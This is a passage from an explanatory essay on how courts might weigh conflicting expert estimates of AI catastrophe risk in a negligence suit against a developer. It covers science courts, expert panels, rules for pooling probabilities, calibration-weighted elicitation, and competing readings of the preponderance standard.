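In 1967, the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a different kind of neutral body, later known as the science court. Advocates for each side of a technical dispute would state their factual claims and question each other before a panel of scientists. The panelists would come from neighboring fields, so they could follow the evidence but would not have already taken a side. They would publish their findings of fact and leave policy to elected officials. A presidential advisory group supported an experiment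 in 1976, but the government never set up a permanent science court.

Critics doubted that anyone could separate facts from values so neatly. The Hand formula makes the separation easier, since the panel could estimate the risk reduction while the court decided whether the developer should have paid $50 million for it. But the panelists would still have to choose how cautious to be where evidence is lacking, which is partly a value judgment.

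Australian courts have a simpler method that needs no neutral expert. In concurrent evidence, which lawyers call "hot tubbing," the parties' experts usually meet before the trial without the lawyers and write a joint statement of what they agree and disagree about. At the trial they sit together while the judge takes them through it. They can respond to each other and ask each other questions, and the lawyers can question them too.

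B and C's joint statement would show the judge that they disagree about both the total risk and the share that the precaution would have removed. The judge could ask C why the total was 1 in 10 and hear B's reply immediately. In an ordinary American trial, the two might testify days apart. But Australian civil trials usually have no jury, and the few American judges who have tried the method have mostly used it in cases without one. Jurors watching a live argument might side with whoever argues best.

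The experts' figures also probably wouldn't move much. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together concerned and skeptical forecasters. After eight weeks they understood each other's positions well, but their estimates had barely changed. A judge should expect concurrent evidence to show why B and C differ, but not to make them agree.

### What an AI panel could measure

The breast implant panels had years of published research to review, and the C8 panel had data on tens of thousands of people. A panel on an AI catastrophe would have to treat the two parts of the risk reduction differently.

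A court could investigate how much of the risk the precaution would remove, much as a scientific panel would. One of the judges in Cecil and Willging's study had to decide whether a planned school for children with disabilities would stand on an earthquake fault. Outstanding experts on both sides disagreed bitterly, and the defendants had refused access for a type of test that might have settled the question. After the trial, the judge reopened the case and appointed an expert, who recommended specific tests. The court ordered the tests, which ruled out the danger.

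A judge could similarly order the developer to give the panel copies of its system, so that the panel could run C's experiment with planted dangerous behavior. The developer might well refuse to give C copies for fear of exposing trade secrets to its opponents, but it would find it harder to refuse a neutral panel that had promised confidentiality.

No test could settle the total risk in the same way. The panelists would have to use judgment, so the outcome would depend heavily on who they were. Many people who know the subject work for AI developers, own shares in them, or receive research money from foundations that worry about AI. Hooper and colleagues suggest that judges use a written questionnaire to find conflicts of interest, and warn that scientists and lawyers seem to define them differently. A questionnaire would identify anyone with a financial tie to the developer. But almost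 everyone who has studied the risk closely has an opinion about it, and a judge can't exclude them all.

The choice of experts could easily decide the case. If the precaution would have removed 10 percent of the risk, the verdict depends on whether the total risk was above 1 in 200. A panel of people like the Forecasting Research Institute's skeptics could easily estimate a lower risk than that, and a panel of people like its concerned forecasters could estimate a higher one.

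Kantrowitz would choose people from neighboring fields, such as statisticians, computer security specialists and engineers who estimate the chance of accidents in aircraft or chemical plants. They would be less likely than AI researchers to have taken a public position on AI. They would need months to learn the subject, though, and might end up relying on AI researchers for the most important judgments. A panel that mixed these outsiders with worried and skeptical AI researchers would probably be the fairest, but it would also be the least likely to agree.

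### The International AI Safety Report

The panel could start from the *International AI Safety Report* instead of first reviewing all the research itself. More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, produced the report with advice from representatives of about 30 countries. They published the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report covers what general-purpose AI systems can do, what harm they might cause and how well safeguards work. It contains no policy recommendations.

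It was written for governments, so neither side in a lawsuit could claim that the other had commissioned it. The edition current when the developer released its system would also help to show what the company could have known at the time. The panelists could take definitions and uncontested facts from it and explain any point on which they disagreed.

It would not give them a probability, because the authors report that experts disagree widely about how likely humans are to lose control of AI and don't try to settle on a figure. They also discuss systems and safeguards in general, while the court needs to know about one precaution for one system. Parts of even the latest edition could be out of date by the time of the trial.

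The report would be hearsay, but Rule 803(18) makes an exception for publications that an expert or the judge recognizes as a reliable authority. A lawyer can read a passage to the jury if an expert relies on it or is asked about it in cross-examination, but the jurors don't receive the document itself. The passages on expert disagreement might be the most useful, because either side could use them against an opposing witness who claimed that everyone in the field accepted their figure.

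### When the panel returns a range

Suppose the judge appoints five panelists. They test the developer's system and agree that the omitted precaution would have removed 10 percent of the risk, but they disagree about the total risk.

| Panelist | Total risk | Risk reduction | Under the Hand formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Not negligent |
| 2 | 1 in 300 | 1 in 3,000 | Not negligent |
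| 3 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | Negligent |
| 4 | 1 in 30 | 1 in 300 | Negligent |
| 5 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | Negligent |

The panel has narrowed the range. Its highest figure is 100 times its lowest, while C's is 10,000 times A's. But the break-even probability of 1 in 2,000 still falls inside the panel's range, so a joint report that put the risk reduction "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100" would not decide the case. It would also omit that three of the five panelists think the precaution was worth its cost. The judge would do better to ask for separate reports, as Jones did in Oregon, each giving the panelist's figure and reasons.

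Deciding by a count of the panelists would also be unsatisfactory. If the judge had appointed another skeptic in place of panelist 3, the majority would have favored the developer. A count also doesn't reflect how far each figure is from the break-even probability. On panelist 5's figure the precaution was worth $1 billion, twenty times its cost, while on panelist 2's it was worth about $33 million, two thirds of its cost. The court would need a rule for combining the five figures into a single estimate of the risk reduction.

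## Combining the experts' figures into one

American law gives jurors no rule for combining experts' figures. *The Consensus Rule* (Cheng, 2022) quotes some instructions they do receive. Under the Seventh Circuit's instruction for civil cases, jurors judge an expert's testimony the same way as any other witness's. Oklahoma's instruction for criminal trials adds that they need not surrender their own judgment to another person's because of that person's education or experience.

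The jurors in the example case could accept B's figure, or reject all three, in which case the plaintiffs would probably lose for lack of proof. They could also choose a figure in between, such as 1 in 1,000, either by combining B's estimate of the total risk with C's estimate of the share removed or because it seemed a fair compromise. Nobody would ask the jurors how they reached that figure, but a judge sitting without a jury, or a panel appointed by the court, would need a method they could defend.

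### Averages that disagree

Pooling means combining several experts' probabilities into one by a stated rule. In the table, p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities from n experts. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 1 in 100 is odds of 1 to 99.

| Rule | Formula | Result for A, B and C | Expected loss avoided | Under the Hand formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
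| Arithmetic mean | (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n | 1 in 297 | $337 million | Negligent |
| Median | The middle figure in order of size | 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | Not negligent |
| Geometric mean of probabilities | The nth root of p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ | 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | Not negligent |
| Geometric mean of odds | The nth root of the experts' odds multiplied together, converted back to a probability | About 1 in 9,970 | $10 million | Not negligent |

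The developer loses under the arithmetic mean and wins under the other three rules, on the same testimony.

C's figure makes up 99 percent of the sum used to calculate the arithmetic mean. If A changed 1 in 1,000,000 to zero, the mean would still be 1 in 297. With three experts, a single estimate of the risk reduction at 1 in 600 raises the arithmetic mean above the break-even probability of 1 in 2,000, even if the other two experts estimate zero. To bring the mean of 1 in 297 below break-even, the developer would need nineteen experts, including A, who gave A's figure.

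The geometric mean has the opposite weakness. If A lowered their estimate from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion, the geometric mean would fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. If A said zero, the geometric mean would be zero whatever B and C said. Neither change would affect the median, because it depends only on the middle estimate.

The two geometric means are almost identical here because the probabilities are small, but they can differ widely when one probability is large. If Yann LeCun's estimate of the chance of extinction is taken as 0.01 percent and combined with Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9 percent, the geometric mean is 1 percent using probabilities and 24 percent using odds, and the arithmetic mean is 50 percent. The 1 percent is hard to defend, because the same method gives a 3 percent chance of survival, and the two chances should add up to 100 percent. They do add up when the method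 uses odds, which gives a 24 percent chance of extinction and a 76 percent chance of survival.

The choice of rule only sometimes changes the outcome. For the five panelists at the end of the last section, the arithmetic mean is 1 in 339, the median is 1 in 1,000 and the geometric mean is about 1 in 980, so the developer is negligent under all three. But if the judge had replaced panelist 3 with someone who agreed with panelist 1, the median would fall to 1 in 3,000 and clear the developer, who would still be negligent under the geometric mean of about 1 in 1,550.

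### What each rule assumes

The arithmetic mean is the right figure if one of the experts is correct and the court thinks each is equally likely to be. A third of 1 in 100, plus a third of each of the other two figures, comes to 1 in 297. The mean is also easy to interpret in money, since it values the precaution at the average of what the three experts would say it is worth.

The geometric mean suits cases where all the experts are estimating the same thing and each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Multiplying the figures together lets those errors cancel. Using odds instead of probabilities helps in a long trial, because the court can pool the figures before or after hearing new evidence and get the same result. For example, if the evidence leads all three experts to triple their odds, the pooled odds triple too. The median assumes least, and it is a sensible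 choice if extreme figures are usually mistakes. It is a poor choice if the expert with the extreme figure has noticed something the others missed.

All of these rules can go wrong when the experts have separate information. Suppose two investigators both start at 1 in 100,000. One studies the developer's training data and the other studies its security, and each finds something that multiplies the odds by ten. Both then testify to 1 in 10,000, so every rule in the table gives that figure. But if the two discoveries are independent, someone who knew about both would multiply the odds by a hundred and get about 1 in 1,000, which would make the developer negligent. In practice, experts on AI risk have mostly read the same arguments, so shared errors are probably a bigger problem than separate evidence. A court should still ask each expert what they know that the others don't.

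### Testing the experts

Equal weights make sense only if the court has no reason to trust one expert more than another. In the late 1980s Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed a method, now called the classical model, that weights each expert's figure by how well that expert does on a test. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, report that analysts have used it in fields such as volcanology, public health and investment banking.

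A court has good reason to test the experts. Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, summarizes 21 studies, with more than 10,000 questions in total, in which people regularly gave ranges that were too narrow. Physicists made the same mistake with the speed of light. For over two decades, their recommended range excluded the best value known today.

The analysts first write test questions from the experts' own field. The experts must not know the answers, but the analysts must know them or expect to learn them during the study. Colson and Cooke rule out general-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate, a low figure with only a 5 percent chance that the true value is below it, and a high figure with only a 5 percent chance that the true value is above it.

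The analysts then calculate a score for statistical accuracy, often called calibration. An expert who answers ten questions should expect the truth to fall outside the low and high figures about once. If it does so three times, the analysts ask how often an expert whose ranges were sound would have luck that bad, and the answer is 7 percent of the time. For four misses it is about 1 percent, and for five 0.2 percent. That percentage, written as a number between 0 and 1, is the score. (The full version also checks how often the truth falls on each side of the middle estimate.)

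An expert could do well on accuracy by giving uselessly wide ranges, so each also receives an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. The analysts weight each expert by the product of the two scores, except that experts whose accuracy is below a cutoff get no weight. Information scores typically differ between experts by a factor of about three, while accuracy scores can differ by factors of hundreds or thousands, so nobody can make up for bad accuracy by giving narrow ranges. The analysts also calculate a weighted mean of the experts' answers to the test questions, to check whether it does better than an equally weighted mean.

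Responsibility for a $100 billion loss could depend on one test question. Suppose A falls below the cutoff, B and C have equal information scores, and B's ranges miss the true answer on one of ten questions. If C's ranges miss four, C gets about 2 percent of the weight, the pooled risk reduction is roughly 1 in 3,400, and the developer isn't negligent. If C's ranges miss three, C gets about 10 percent, the pooled risk reduction is above 1 in 1,000, and the developer is negligent.

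### Does the testing work?

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) compared several ways of predicting the answers to test questions. The simplest was to average the experts' middle estimates. Combining the experts' full ranges improved on that average by 29 percent with equal weights and by 58 percent with weights based on performance. So about half the gain came from asking experts how unsure they were, which a court could do without testing them.

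Other researchers have questioned the method. Bolger and Rowe evaluated it, and Cooke (2015) replied in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* that they hadn't used a large amount of published performance data. Researchers also disagreed about a study that used expert judgment to project how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea, and de Vries and van de Wal (2016) replied to the study's defenders in *Response to commentary by J. L. Bamber, W. P. Aspinall*. A judge applying *Daubert* would find that the method has peer-reviewed publications and a measured error rate, which is more than most forecasts of AI risk have, but also that some experts are willing to testify that it is flawed.

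Most of the measured errors, though, are errors on test questions. As Colson and Cooke acknowledge, analysts can rarely check the experts' answers to the real question, because they consult experts when nobody can measure the answer. The method therefore assumes that experts who do well on the test questions will also do well on the real one. That is plausible for the toxicity of a new chemical in humans, which Colson and Cooke describe as an ideal subject, since experts can reason from the chemical's effects on animals and researchers could in principle measure its toxicity in humans.

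Analysts could test the experts fairly directly on the share of the risk that a precaution would remove. They could ask how many of 200 planted faults a team of testers would find, run the trial, and score the answers. For the total risk, they would have to ask about something else, such as how often users will get around a safeguard or when a model will pass a certain exam. The Forecasting Research Institute found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on questions like these and their estimates of long-term risk, so a good score would be little help in deciding whether 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 is closer to the truth.

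Test questions about rare events would not help much, for the reason Narayanan and Kapoor gave about track records. Morgan also doubts that anyone has much skill at predicting outcomes that depend on how people and societies behave. An AI catastrophe could depend on what a terrorist attempts or how quickly a company reacts.

A weighted average might nevertheless impress a jury more than it should. Rae and Alexander, in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, observe that people trust a safety analysis more when it uses several experts and a formal technique for combining their views. They ask whether that extra confidence is justified, and nobody has shown that it is for the total risk from a new AI system.

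### When the experts have different theories

Suppose A's figure is tiny because A believes that systems of this kind can't form their own plans, and C's is large because C believes they can. At least one of them is wrong about how the system works, and averaging their figures won't show which. Keith argued in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* (1996) that analysts should seldom combine judgments that rest on different theories, since the share of experts who hold a theory isn't the probability that it is true. Morgan thinks it is generally better to show the whole range, and that a combination of experts who use very different models "may not adequately represent anyone's judgment."

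Morgan adds that analysts should definitely not combine experts' estimates before putting them into a nonlinear calculation, one whose result is not a weighted sum of the inputs, such as multiplying the total risk by the share removed. Suppose the court also hears D, who puts the total risk at 1 in 2 and the share removed at 0.01 percent. The median total among the four experts is then 5.5 percent and the median share is 1 percent. Multiplying those gives a risk reduction of about 1 in 1,800, and the developer is negligent. But if each expert multiplies first, the median of the four results is about 1 in 13,300, and the developer isn't negligent. With the first method, the court would find negligence even though three of the four experts think the precaution wasn't worth its cost. A court that combines the experts' figures should therefore combine their final estimates of the risk reduction.

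Showing the range of experts' figures is good advice for a government, which can look for a policy that works whichever expert is right. A court, however, has to decide whether the developer pays. If the jury picks one expert's figure, it gives that expert all the weight and the others none. This is also a way of combining the figures, and it needs a reason as much as an average does.

A pooled figure also doesn't have to match anyone's theory. A doctor may be unable to tell whether a patient has an infection that kills half the people who catch it or one that is harmless. If both are equally likely, the doctor should put the risk of death at 25 percent, although neither infection has that death rate. In the same way, 1 in 297 could describe the court's own uncertainty about A, B and C.

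This reply justifies averaging but not equal weights. Morgan recommends choosing experts to cover all the main views in a field, and lawyers choose theirs to win, so the number of witnesses for a theory doesn't show how likely it is in either case. The court would have to judge how likely each theory is. Under the arithmetic mean, a weight of only about 4 percent on C's theory is enough to make the developer negligent if B's gets the rest, or about 5 percent if A's does. The developer's lawyers would therefore have to persuade the court to be more than 95 percent sure that C is wrong.

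That demand gets harder to accept as the claims get more extreme, though it may sound reasonable for a company that skipped a $50 million precaution. A witness who put the risk reduction at 1 in 2 would need a weight of only about 1 in 1,000. The judge can exclude witnesses who have no basis for their claims, but under an arithmetic mean the plaintiffs still gain by finding the most alarming witness the judge will admit.

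### Following the field instead of the witness

Under Cheng's proposed Rule 702A, jurors would decide what the relevant scientific community believes about a fact, rather than which witness is right, and would have to treat that belief as true. Cheng shares Learned Hand's doubt that jurors can judge between experts, and he doubts that judges can either. Both sides could still call experts, but mainly to report what their field thinks. Jurors could also use surveys of the research, or consensus statements such as those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

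Cheng counts a position as the consensus when even the dissenters would agree that it represents their community. This requires more than a majority but not unanimity. The rule covers only facts, so the jury would still decide whether the developer should have paid for the precaution.

No court has to follow this proposal, and it has critics. Schachtman Law's *Further Thoughts on Cheng’s Consensus Rule* objects that it would end the judge's role as gatekeeper, which the Supreme Court has endorsed in four cases. Evans, a social scientist at Cardiff University, would keep an admissibility hearing and have judges use the consensus to decide which experts may testify and how much weight they deserve. He develops the idea with Caudill and Collins in *Judges Should Be Discerning Consensus, Not Evaluating Scientific Expertise* (2024).

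A court would find no expert consensus to follow on the probability of an AI catastrophe. Answers to the latest AI Impacts survey varied so widely that many researchers would deny that its median of 10 percent represents their field. The court's figure would also depend on which community it chose, because AI researchers and superforecasters have given very different estimates.

When a field is divided, Cheng's rule leaves the decision to the jury, because he did not want plaintiffs to lose every such case. He thinks jurors should follow one of the established schools of thought instead of inventing their own theory. They could adopt B's view or C's, but probably not 1 in 297, which is neither view's figure. He concedes that when experts are divided, a court can't do much better than a coin flip.

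His approach could still settle part of the case. No scientific community has studied the facts of a particular accident, so he suggests that jurors ask which method the field would use and defer to an expert who applies it. Computer security researchers might well agree on how to measure the share of planted faults that another round of testing would catch. If that share turned out to be 10 percent, B's and C's schools would find the precaution worth its cost, but A's would not.

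## Applying "more likely than not" to a claim about a probability

After hearing A, B and C, jurors must decide whether the plaintiffs have proved their case. Most American civil suits use the preponderance standard, which requires a claim to be more likely true than not. Pandya (2025) explains in *Relevance, Probative Value, and Preponderance of the Evidence* that jurors must answer yes or no. If a case depends on a single fact, the plaintiff wins when the probability of that fact, given the evidence, is above 50 percent. Pardo (2009), in *Second-Order Proof Rules*, gives two purposes for the standard. It keeps the total number of wrong verdicts low, as long as the evidence is a good guide to the truth, and it divides the risk of a wrong verdict roughly equally between the two sides.

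The preponderance standard is harder to apply to a claim about a probability than to a claim such as "the driver was speeding." A juror might be 30 percent confident that the precaution would have lowered the risk by 1 in 100, and 70 percent confident that it would have lowered it by 1 in 10,000. The 30 and 70 percent are second-order probabilities, which measure how strongly the juror believes that a given probability is correct. The standard includes no rule for how a juror should combine them with the experts' figures.

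### Two readings of the plaintiffs' burden

The plaintiffs might have to show that the risk reduction more likely than not exceeded the break-even probability of 1 in 2,000 (the break-even reading).

Under the alternative, the expected-saving reading, the plaintiffs prove the underlying facts by a preponderance, such as what the developer knew about its system and what another round of testing would have cost. The jurors then average the possible risk reductions, weighting each by how strongly they believe in it, and multiply that average by the loss to get the expected saving. Finally, they ask whether the expected saving exceeds the cost of the precaution.

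Suppose the jurors find A, B and C equally believable. The plaintiffs lose on the break-even reading, because the jurors are two-thirds confident that the reduction was too small. But the plaintiffs win on the expected-saving reading, because equal weights give an arithmetic mean of 1 in 297 and an expected saving of about $337 million.

| Belief in A, B and C | Belief that the reduction was above break-even | Expected saving | Break-even reading | Expected-saving reading |
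|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 33% | $337 million | Not negligent | Negligent |
| 20%, 20% and 60% | 60% | $602 million | Negligent | Negligent |
| 45%, 45% and 10% | 10% | $105 million | Not negligent | Negligent |
| 49%, 49% and 2% | 2% | $25 million | Not negligent | Not negligent |

The break-even reading depends on the median of the jurors' range of beliefs and the expected-saving reading depends on the mean, so the two readings differ in the same way as the median and mean of the experts' figures. On the break-even reading, the plaintiffs need the jurors to be more than 50 percent confident in C, but on the expected-saving reading they need only about 5 percent confidence.

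The expected-saving reading can also favor the developer. Suppose the jurors are 60 percent confident that the precaution reduced the risk by 1 in 1,900, just above break-even, and 40 percent confident that it was useless. They would find negligence on the break-even reading, but the expected saving is only about $32 million, so the developer was right not to spend $50 million. The expected-saving reading helps plaintiffs when jurors see a small chance that the precaution was worth far more than it cost, as is usual when experts disagree about a catastrophe.

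The judge's instructions might not tell jurors which reading to use. Pandya notes that instructions mostly explain the standard in words, such as "more likely than not," rather than numbers. Two jurors with the same beliefs about A, B and C could therefore reach different conclusions and both say they had followed the instruction. A juror who worked out an expected saving of $337 million would be confident that the developer was negligent. The other might ask whether C was probably right and conclude that the plaintiffs had failed to prove negligence.

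### Is a probability a fact to be proved?

The break-even reading treats the risk reduction as a fact, like the speed of a car. The main argument for it is that plaintiffs are supposed to prove what they claim. If it were enough for the jurors to be 5 percent confident in C, plaintiffs could win $100 billion from a developer based on testimony that the jurors think is almost certainly wrong.

Clermont (2018), in *Common Sense on Standards of Proof*, offers some support for this argument. He writes that the standard of proof applies to vague and normative terms like "negligent" in the same way as to yes-or-no facts. If he is right, plaintiffs can't escape the standard by calling breach a judgment. But this doesn't settle which question jurors should ask about the risk. They could be well over 50 percent confident that the developer was negligent because the expected saving was so large.

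The argument for the expected-saving reading starts from how careful people behave. Suppose three equally good mechanics inspect a small plane. Two think the engine is safe, and the third thinks it has a 1 in 100 chance of failing in flight. A careful pilot wouldn't take off just because the engine is probably safe. A reasonable developer would likewise take into account a danger that is unlikely but severe.

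The experts' figures are degrees of belief, so there may also be no true risk reduction that one of them got right. A juror with no reason to prefer one expert's figure over another's can use the average, 1 in 297, directly in the Hand formula.

The best reply is that disagreements about probabilities often depend on disagreements about facts. A and C, for example, might give such different figures because only C believes that such systems can form their own plans. If this counts as an underlying fact that the plaintiffs must prove, and the jurors are only one-third confident that C is right about it, they must assume that the systems can't form plans. They would then use A's figure alone, and the developer would win on the expected-saving reading too.

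A court could avoid this by asking what anyone could have known when the developer released the system. The plaintiffs should have to prove ordinary facts about the past, such as that an engineer warned the managers about a failed test. Whether such systems can form their own plans, however, may have been an open scientific question at the time. The developer had to decide without knowing the answer, so the jurors should judge how well it allowed for both possibilities. Some cases would be hard to classify, such as when the developer could have answered the question with a cheap experiment. But the expected-saving reading fits the Hand formula better, because the formula concerns the developer's decision.

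### Lost chances in medical cases

Courts sometimes require plaintiffs to prove a probability. The clearest examples are medical cases in which a doctor's mistake reduced a patient's chance of recovery.

Claims Journal's *Mass. High Court* (2008) describes the case of Kimiyoshi Matsuyama, who complained of stomach pains for several years before his doctor ordered tests in May 1999. The tests pointed to stomach cancer, and he died five months later at 46. His family's experts said that an earlier diagnosis would have given him a 37.5 percent chance of surviving for five years, according to PastPaperHero's *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum, 452 Mass. 1, 890 N.E.2d 819 (2008)*, a summary for law students. He would probably have died even with an earlier diagnosis, so his family couldn't show that the doctor's negligence had more likely than not caused his death.

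The highest court in Massachusetts allowed the family to recover for the lost chance instead. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum*, Chief Justice Marshall (2008) wrote that a person's prospects of surviving are "something of value," even when they were already below 50 percent. The jury had awarded $328,125 for the lost chance, 37.5 percent of $875,000. In *Renzi v. Paredes*, Marshall (2008) also allowed a lost-chance claim for a patient whose chance of survival had fallen from above 50 percent to below it.

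*Loss of Chance* (2022), a model jury instruction from Massachusetts, requires the plaintiff to prove that, more likely than not, the patient lost at least some chance of a better outcome and the doctor's negligence caused the loss. The jurors write down the patient's chance without the negligence and the chance with it, subtract the second from the first, and multiply the difference by the full damages. They must take the percentages from expert testimony that relies on data the medical community has analyzed and accepted. In *Curreri v. Isihara*, an expert testified that the patient's tumor would have been smaller and easier to treat. The appeals court held that this was not enough without evidence of the probability of survival. It vacated the judgment and ordered a new trial, according to Midpage, a legal research site.

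The developer could cite these cases to argue that a probability is a fact that plaintiffs must prove with good data. But a survival rate, unlike the chance of an AI catastrophe, is a measured frequency, so a witness can be right or wrong about it. The percentages also affect only the damages, which jurors consider after deciding whether the doctor was careless. The instruction doesn't cover what jurors should do if they can't choose between two experts' survival rates. The cases show that courts can treat a probability as a fact, but not that they must do so when judging whether someone took enough care.

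The victims of an AI catastrophe must also prove causation, and the same cases suggest this would be difficult. Even C thinks the precaution would have prevented only one catastrophe in ten. Unless an investigation shows that the omitted tests would have caught this particular failure, a developer found in breach could still win the case by arguing that the catastrophe would probably have happened anyway.

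A claim for a lost chance would help the victims, but the court in *Matsuyama* limited its decision to medical malpractice. Even in medical cases, as of a 2015 count, 24 states had adopted some version of the doctrine and 17 had rejected it.

If a court extended the doctrine to AI, it would have to choose how to calculate damages. On C's figures, the precaution would have raised the chance of avoiding a catastrophe from 90 percent to 91 percent. Under the Massachusetts method, the victims would recover that difference, 1 percent of $100 billion, or $1 billion. But a catastrophe has now happened, and the precaution would have prevented one in ten catastrophes. If damages were based on that share, the victims would recover 10 percent, or $10 billion. The larger sum better measures what they lost, because they are not in the 90 percent of cases where nothing went wrong.

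### Comparing the two sides' accounts

Some scholars think 50 percent is the wrong way to express the preponderance standard in the first place. Cheng (2013) argues in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof* that jurors really compare the plaintiff's account of what happened with the defendant's. On his ratio test, the plaintiff wins if

probability of the plaintiff's account ÷ probability of the defendant's account > 1,

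with both probabilities taking all the evidence into account. If the defendant offers several accounts, jurors compare the plaintiff's with each of them separately.

When only breach is in dispute, Cheng's test gives the same result as a 50 percent threshold on the break-even reading. Suppose the jurors in the example case are 30 percent confident in A, 30 percent in B and 40 percent in C. If the accounts are compared separately, C's beats each of the others by four to three, which favors the plaintiffs even though the jurors are 60 percent confident that the precaution wasn't worth its cost. But Cheng allows a party to combine accounts within a single legal element. A driver accused of negligence, for example, can claim to have driven carefully without naming an exact speed. A's and B's accounts both concern breach, so the developer can combine them and win by 60 to 40.

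The test makes a difference when the developer also disputes causation. Suppose the jurors are 60 percent confident about breach and, independently, 60 percent confident about causation. The probability that the plaintiffs are right about both is 36 percent, so they would lose if they had to prove the whole claim to more than 50 percent. On Cheng's test they win, because each alternative is less likely: breach without causation (24 percent), causation without breach (24 percent), and neither (16 percent).

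Clermont objects that a defendant may deny the plaintiff's account without offering a rival one. Cheng answers that if a defendant stays silent, jurors will construct the best account they can for it.

Cheng also admits that his test can ignore base rates, or how common something is before considering the evidence in the case. He thinks courts start by treating both sides' accounts as equally probable, then ask which account makes the evidence more probable. The plaintiff would always win on this approach if the accident would rarely happen without negligence, even if negligence were rarer still.

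That approach could greatly help the victims of an AI catastrophe. C's estimate of the total risk is ten times B's and a thousand times A's. A juror who started with equal belief in all three and counted the catastrophe as evidence would be about 91 percent confident in C. The plaintiffs would then win even on the break-even reading.

The developer would reply that the catastrophe had not yet happened when it made its decision. This reply is good if the probability is part of a judgment about the decision, but weaker if the probability is a fact about the system, because later events can be evidence of an earlier fact. A developer that insists on the break-even reading may therefore find it harder to stop the jurors from using hindsight.

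### Belief, disbelief and the amount of evidence

A juror might listen to all three experts and conclude that nobody knows. Clermont's account of the standard of proof allows for this. He thinks jurors should start with no belief either way. As the evidence comes in, they form some belief that a claim is true and some belief that it is false, and leave the rest uncommitted. The plaintiff wins if belief exceeds disbelief, as in Clermont's example of 0.40 belief, 0.20 disbelief and 0.40 uncommitted.

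Suppose a juror's belief that the risk reduction was above break-even is 0.15 and disbelief is 0.10. The plaintiffs would lose if they needed belief above 0.5, but they might win on Clermont's approach. He would probably want a clearer difference, because he prefers a rough scale of words to decimals and expects belief to be at least one step above disbelief, such as a "substantial possibility" against a "reasonable possibility." If the juror instead divided all belief equally among A, B and C, disbelief would be twice as strong as belief and the developer would win.

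Clermont reports that Ronald Allen, another evidence scholar, considers the logic behind this approach fallacious. A more practical problem is that jurors can't use uncommitted belief in the Hand formula, because they can't multiply it by $100 billion. Clermont says that anyone placing a bet has to divide their uncommitted belief between the possible outcomes, and the developer was effectively placing a bet when it decided not to spend $50 million. Clermont also accepts ordinary probability for predictions, such as those a judge makes before granting a temporary injunction. Jurors could use his method to decide whether the plaintiffs had proved a fact about the past, but they would still need ordinary probabilities to calculate the expected saving.

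The law professor Dale Nance distinguishes how strongly the evidence favors one side from how much relevant evidence there is. Lawyers often call both the weight of the evidence. Three experts' opinions might favor the developer by two to one and still be a poor basis for a verdict if someone could easily have learned more. Nance would generally let the jury decide how strongly the evidence favors one side and have the judge make sure that the parties produce the evidence they reasonably can. In the example case, if the developer could provide copies of its system for testing, a judge could refuse to let the jury guess what share of the risk the precaution would have removed.

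Courts are already similarly wary of bare statistics. In a well-known hypothetical that Cheng discusses, a blue bus forces a driver off the road at night, and the only evidence against the Blue Bus Company is that it runs 80 percent of the blue buses in town. Most courts would not award damages on that evidence. Cheng argues that this is because the company's market share would be about the same whichever company's bus was involved. A survey in which researchers gave a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe has the same weakness, because they would have given the same answer whether or not this developer's precaution was worth its cost.

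Nance's approach makes a court decide how much evidence is enough, which is difficult. A court could ask for a reasonable number of tests of the share of the risk removed, but better evidence about the total risk from a new kind of system may not exist. If a court insisted on that evidence anyway, developers would be safest from lawsuits when they released the systems that people understood least.

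### The cost of each kind of mistake

A 50 percent threshold makes sense if wrongly holding a defendant liable is as bad as wrongly letting one off. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, rejects that assumption and would set the threshold wherever it does society the most good. A lower threshold deters more harmful conduct, but it also makes people who did nothing wrong more likely to lose in court, which discourages useful conduct, an effect he calls chilling.

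Kaplow's approach is simplest when an authority is deciding whether to allow a future activity. He thinks an examiner should demand more assurance from someone who will drive a truck full of hazardous substances than from an ordinary driver. By the same logic, a small probability of great harm can justify prohibiting an activity.

Suppose a regulator had to decide, before the release, whether to require the $50 million precaution, and knew that either B or C was right. If C is right, failing to require it costs an expected $950 million, the $1 billion saving minus the price. If B is right, requiring it wastes an expected $40 million. The regulator should require it if C has more than about a 4 percent chance of being right ($40 million divided by $990 million). The expected-saving reading gives the same threshold because it also depends on the size of each mistake.

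By contrast, a verdict after a catastrophe comes too late to prevent the loss, so it can only change what other developers do. Kaplow argues that the right threshold then depends on how many of them would take worthwhile precautions and how much useful activity they would give up. If the fear of a $100 billion verdict kept a valuable medical system off the market, a 4 percent threshold could do more harm than good. But he also points out that when investigations begin only after a harm has occurred, preventing harms spares innocent people from investigation, which favors a lower threshold, other things being equal.

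No court could measure these effects well for AI developers, and trial judges aren't free to choose a new threshold for each case. Pardo quotes the Supreme Court's explanation that the parties must know at the outset how the law will divide the risk of error. Kaplow's argument is therefore more useful to a legislature, or to a high court choosing between the two readings, than to a jury.

### Who loses when the evidence is balanced or thin

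The plaintiffs have the burden of persuasion, so they lose if the jurors find the case evenly balanced. Pardo treats this as a slight extra risk that plaintiffs bear in an otherwise roughly equal system. But the two readings produce ties in different cases. Suppose the jurors reject A and find B and C equally believable. On the break-even reading that is a tie, and the developer wins. On the expected-saving reading the plaintiffs win, because the precaution would have saved an expected $505 million, far more than the $50 million that would produce a tie. The developer would win a tie on that reading too, because Hand's formula makes a defendant liable only if the burden is less than the expected loss.

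The plaintiffs also have the burden of production, which Kaplow defines as how much evidence a party must present to avoid losing by default. The judge decides whether they have met it, normally assuming that the jurors would believe the plaintiffs' witnesses. If C gives admissible testimony that the risk reduction was 1 in 100, the plaintiffs have met this burden for breach on either reading, however many experts the developer calls.

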